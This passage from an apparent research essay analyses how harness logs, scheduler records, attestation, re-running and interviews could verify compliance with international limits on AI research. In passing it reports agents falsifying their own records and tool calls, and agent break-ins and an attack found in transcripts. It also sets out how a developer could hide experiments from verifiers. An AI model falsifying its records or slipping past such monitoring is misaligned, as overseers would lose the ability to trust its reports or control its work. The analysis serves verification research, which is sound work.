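Signatures, hash chains and copies of the latest hash held by an outside party don't reveal omitted experiments, because an experiment that never entered the log doesn't affect them. Likewise, the hash chain still verified after aider falsified its own record. An outside copy of the hash only forces the developer to decide earlier to hide the work, possibly before it knows that an inspection is coming.

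Approval also needs an independent record if an agreement allows research only with permission and a person must approve each experiment and its settings. In the worked example of Zhao and colleagues, an agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation of an email, but the separate server that issues permissions had no matching entry, so the confirmation did not count. A harness record of a researcher approving twenty training runs would have the same weakness.

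These results hold verification to a very high standard, since a sound rule may never be wrong. Real verifiers accept some risk of error, and Zhao and colleagues leave out sampling and the question of which errors are too small to matter. Suppose a verifier starts with a 10% suspicion that a restricted experiment took place. An honest developer always produces clean records, and a dishonest one manages to do so with probability $q$. After the verifier receives clean records, its suspicion should be

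$$P(\text{violation}\mid\text{clean records})=\frac{0.1\,q}{0.1\,q+0.9}.$$

The suspicion stays at 10% if hiding the experiment is certain to work ($q=1$), but falls to about 2% if hiding works only one time in five ($q=0.2$). Clean records are therefore useful evidence when an experiment is hard to hide. A developer that controls the harness can easily leave out a whole session, so $q$ is probably close to 1 unless some other record or a member of staff might reveal the omission.

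### Where a real laboratory differs from the model

A developer has little reason to invent evidence against itself, so a verifier can reasonably assume that it does not record actions that never happened. This assumption is less reasonable for the agents, some of which falsified tool calls in OpenAI's transcripts. If an agent invented an entry about a forbidden sweep, an honest developer could look guilty. A verifier should therefore look for the job in the scheduler's log before declaring the claim contradicted.

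A developer might also invent permitted experiments to account for the GPU time that a forbidden one used. So proving a violation is harder without this assumption. Supporting the claim is still at least as hard, because the two worlds in the proof remain possible.

A bigger problem is whether the systems that write the records are independent of the party being audited. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the independent writers are a mail gateway and a permission server run by other teams in the same firm. That is enough to check whether one team followed company policy. Under an international agreement, the audited party is the whole company, perhaps backed by its government, so a scheduler log from another team would still come from the audited party.

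Even an honest, independent writer may not know who took an action. In another part of their example, the gateway records four emails, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The verdict on the fourth is undecidable, because the gateway identifies only the account that sent it, which a person could also have used. Research clusters have the same problem whenever agents share accounts with staff.

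For AI research, the hardest part may be the policy itself. Zhao and colleagues say their method can't check rules that depend on meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information", and a rule about research topics also depends on meaning. A draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, shows the difficulty. Its *Article VIII* restricts five kinds of research, including improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would make the models more capable or AI development more efficient.

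It is unclear whether the learning-rate sweep would count, because the agent tested only a small model and the improvement may disappear in a larger one. Two inspectors with access to every record could reasonably disagree. The draft would also let an international body change the categories, so the same experiment might be permitted on 10 March and banned on 20 March. That is a good reason for the claim to name the version of the list.

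The corollaries give only necessary conditions. An independent list of launches removes one obstacle to supporting the claim, but the verifier also needs to know that no job can run without appearing on it. Zhao and colleagues constructed their example for teaching and have not tested the method on real records.

### What existing proposals ask for

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on chips and people. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals into 34 categories, including on-site inspectors, chip registries, satellite images and the re-running of declared work. None of the categories is for agent records. The paper also excludes ordinary processors, where agents do much of their work.

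The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, published a short account of its proposals in March 2026. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that data centers log what their chips do, that inspectors re-run some of this work on hardware both sides trust, and that outside measurements such as power draw help classify the rest. It also proposes whistleblower programs and interviews. These measures are mainly meant to show that nobody is conducting large-scale training, and the summary does not discuss harness records.

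Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews, and national intelligence. In every layer, the verifier has to check that chips are used as declared, that those uses are permitted, and that there are no undeclared uses. The last check is the same completeness problem, but for computing power instead of log entries.

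Agent records would fit into this scheme more easily than its emphasis on hardware suggests, because developers would have to declare how they use their models, including the prompts and outputs that make up an agent's conversation with its model. The scheme covers computing on the scale of thousands of chips running for several months, so it could miss a small experiment. But if the agents' requests ran on the same large service as other users' requests, the declaration might still include the conversation in which an agent planned that experiment.

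*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, starts from more pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centers. It concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. One of its schemes combines special verification hardware in data centers with a mutually verified data center, where each side can run checks without exposing its secrets. Harness records could be among the material checked there.

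For automated research, IFP proposes that companies voluntarily publish how often people review or intervene in each type of task, and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. A scheduler's records can show how much computing power each experiment used, but determining who designed it requires a harness record or something similar. IFP also proposes government guidelines that would include specifications for monitoring agents.

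To verify international agreements, IFP suggests power metering, secure chips, spot checks and "AI inspectors". An AI inspector is a trusted AI system that reads sensitive material, gives only a minimal answer (such as whether anyone broke the agreement), and then has its memory wiped. AI inspectors would suit agent transcripts well, because the transcripts are long and contain many secrets. IFP considers none of these technologies mature, and reports that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification.

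The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* relies more on people. Article VIII would require countries to monitor "controlled" research and open it to international review. Article IX suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. Neither article mentions agent records, but the duty to monitor could include them, and the list of mechanisms is open-ended. Such records would become more important as agents took over the work, because a person who supervises hundreds of agents may be unable to tell an interviewer what most of them did.

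Scher comes closest to asking for the records themselves. His mechanisms include an AI system that screens an organization's code, experiment logs and research documents, and classification of everything that goes into and out of models on monitored chips, including tool use. He expects automated checks like these to be the best way to monitor organizations that have declared themselves, and notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But outsiders would need proof that the screening covered all the relevant work. Inspectors also cannot request records from secret data centers they don't know about, and Scher considers such sites the hardest problem.

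### Inspecting the harness

A verifier can depend less on the developer by checking the harness, the software that writes the record. The verifier would first read the harness's source code to confirm that it writes an entry for every tool call. The developer would then run this harness in a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the processor isolates even from the operating system. The processor computes a hash of the loaded code and uses a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer to sign a report containing that hash. If the hash matches the version the verifier approved, the verifier knows that this version started. This procedure is called remote attestation, and *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that it works even though the verifier cannot directly inspect the machine.

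Attestation would make it much harder for a developer to replace the approved harness with one that skips entries. An inspector might also find accidental gaps, such as the tool calls that SWE-agent rejects and never saves. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), however, the protection depends on the quality of the isolated environment, an up-to-date list of approved versions, and trust in the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current implementations, and a developer's physical access to the chips is an advantage in doing so.

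Attestation also covers only what runs inside the protected environment. If an agent's commands run in an ordinary container, someone could still falsify their output before it reaches the harness. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes technologies that attest a whole virtual machine, including the agent's software and the model's weights. Attesting all of this would cover more, but twenty training runs on a cluster would still be outside that machine.

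*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes it as a significant engineering challenge to adapt these environments to language models, which need a lot of memory and stream their output.

More basically, a verifier cannot conclude from an attested harness that the developer has no other harness. The verifier would also have to inspect new versions often, because researchers' tools change quickly.

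The trade secrets at risk are mainly in the harness code, which may contain valuable instructions and tools. The transcripts could stay private if the protected environment also ran an agreed test on them and released only the result. Both sides could examine the test program beforehand. But a verifier who receives only "pass" or "fail" can't tell whether the test misclassified an experiment.

### Keeping and comparing a second account

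For the March claim, a verifier with a small budget should probably start with the list of jobs, because omission is the easiest way to cheat. If an outside party runs the scheduler and the machines accept work only from that scheduler, the developer can't add the learning-rate sweep without changing an independent record. The corollary on coverage then no longer rules out support for the claim. An outside party that runs the agents' sandboxes could do the same for work on ordinary processors.

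A scheduler log would not show the purpose of a job or the separate experiments inside a long reservation. But a competitor who saw the log could use the size and timing of jobs to infer when a major training run began and how the developer divides its computing power.

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) monitor agents from outside and link their actions to scheduler job numbers, but they assume that the defender controls the cluster. If a developer owns the cluster, the record would not be independent of that developer.

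The verifier can then check each account against the other. Suppose the scheduler lists 412 jobs for March. The harness records account for 409 of them and also list two jobs that the scheduler never received. The three unexplained jobs may be forbidden experiments, or the developer may have deleted their sessions after 30 days. The two extra entries may be made up, or the jobs may have run elsewhere. None of this contradicts the claim yet, but the verifier now has five jobs to ask about instead of several hundred.

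This comparison needs only job numbers, times and hashes, so the developer would have to reveal the text of a session only where something doesn't match. Cankaya and colleagues use hashes in a similar way for network traffic, but don't address whether the declared work is compliant. A person or an automated system still has to read the transcripts of the 409 matching jobs to determine whether they are compliant.

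When a developer rents its machines, the cloud provider could keep a second set of records. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that when one company's agent delegates work to another company's agent, both need records that an auditor can cross-reference. A developer that owns its data centers has no outside party to keep a second set unless an agreement provides one.

### Re-running experiments and questioning people

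A verifier can test whether recorded experiments are genuine by re-running a sample of them with the recorded code, data and settings and comparing the results. If a developer disguised a forbidden experiment as a harmless one and made up the result, the new result would probably differ from the recorded one. The developer could avoid this by also running the harmless version, but it would then have to explain the extra GPU time.

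Samples have to be large to catch rare disguises. If $m$ of $N$ recorded jobs are disguised and the verifier re-runs $n$ of them, the chance of picking at least one disguised job is roughly

$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^m.$$

If ten of 2,000 recorded jobs are disguised, a verifier who re-runs 100 jobs chosen at random has a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. A 95% chance requires re-running about 520 jobs, or about a quarter of the total. This method can't detect an experiment that is missing from the record, because the sample is drawn only from recorded jobs.

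A training run is much easier to repeat than an agent's whole session. *Proof of Execution* (2026) treats agent execution as non-deterministic by default, so a second session could take a different path even if nobody lied about the first. A training run may not repeat exactly either, so the verifier needs to decide in advance how much difference to accept, such as whether a loss of 3.383 is close enough to the 3.381 recorded for the winning run.

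Re-running exposes more trade secrets than any other remedy, because it needs the code, the data and sometimes the model's weights. Baker and colleagues propose re-running on a computing cluster whose security both sides can confirm, and letting only a small amount of information leave it.

Interviews can reveal reasons that people discussed in a meeting but never gave to an agent. They could also reveal a harness that the verifier did not know about. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent, since it gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, as Scher notes. Harness records would make interviews more useful, because an inspector could ask a researcher why job 48213 ran and compare the answer with the agent's stated hypothesis.

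But people can lie, and it is hard to confine an interview to one question, since a researcher who explains one experiment may also reveal plans for others. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. An advantage of whistleblower programs is that the verifier doesn't need to know whom to ask. Scher cites a US program for reporting financial misconduct that pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

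### When the developer's own records are enough

Voluntary reports are much easier to verify. When a company publishes the share of its research that agents lead, the figure covers all of that research, so a few missing sessions hardly change it. The company also has less reason to falsify its records if no limit depends on the figure. Checking every figure through an outside scheduler would cost a lot and might lead companies to publish less.

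There is also some evidence that developers report things that embarrass them. Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins it found in its own transcripts. OpenAI published a report on its agents' attack, although according to IFP, neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required it to disclose the attack. Developer-written records are well suited to showing that incidents happened, because one authentic entry is enough to establish that something went wrong. These cases can't show how many incidents companies have kept to themselves.

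The argument becomes weaker once a number has consequences. IFP proposes thresholds for automated research that would trigger efforts to move people and computing power to other work. A company close to such a threshold would have a motive to leave out sessions or reclassify them, even if it had reported honestly for years. It would therefore be sensible for companies to keep the underlying transcripts now and regularly give an outside party hashes of them. This takes little effort, and a later verifier could at least check that nobody had altered the transcripts after they were hashed.

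European law already has a logging requirement, though for a different purpose. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". Zhao and colleagues report that the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and law enforcement. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028.

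AI research is not one of the listed uses, so Article 12 would probably not cover most agents that do research inside a laboratory. Where it does apply, it requires the system to be able to record events, but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A log written only by the provider's software could meet that requirement and still not be able to support the March claim.
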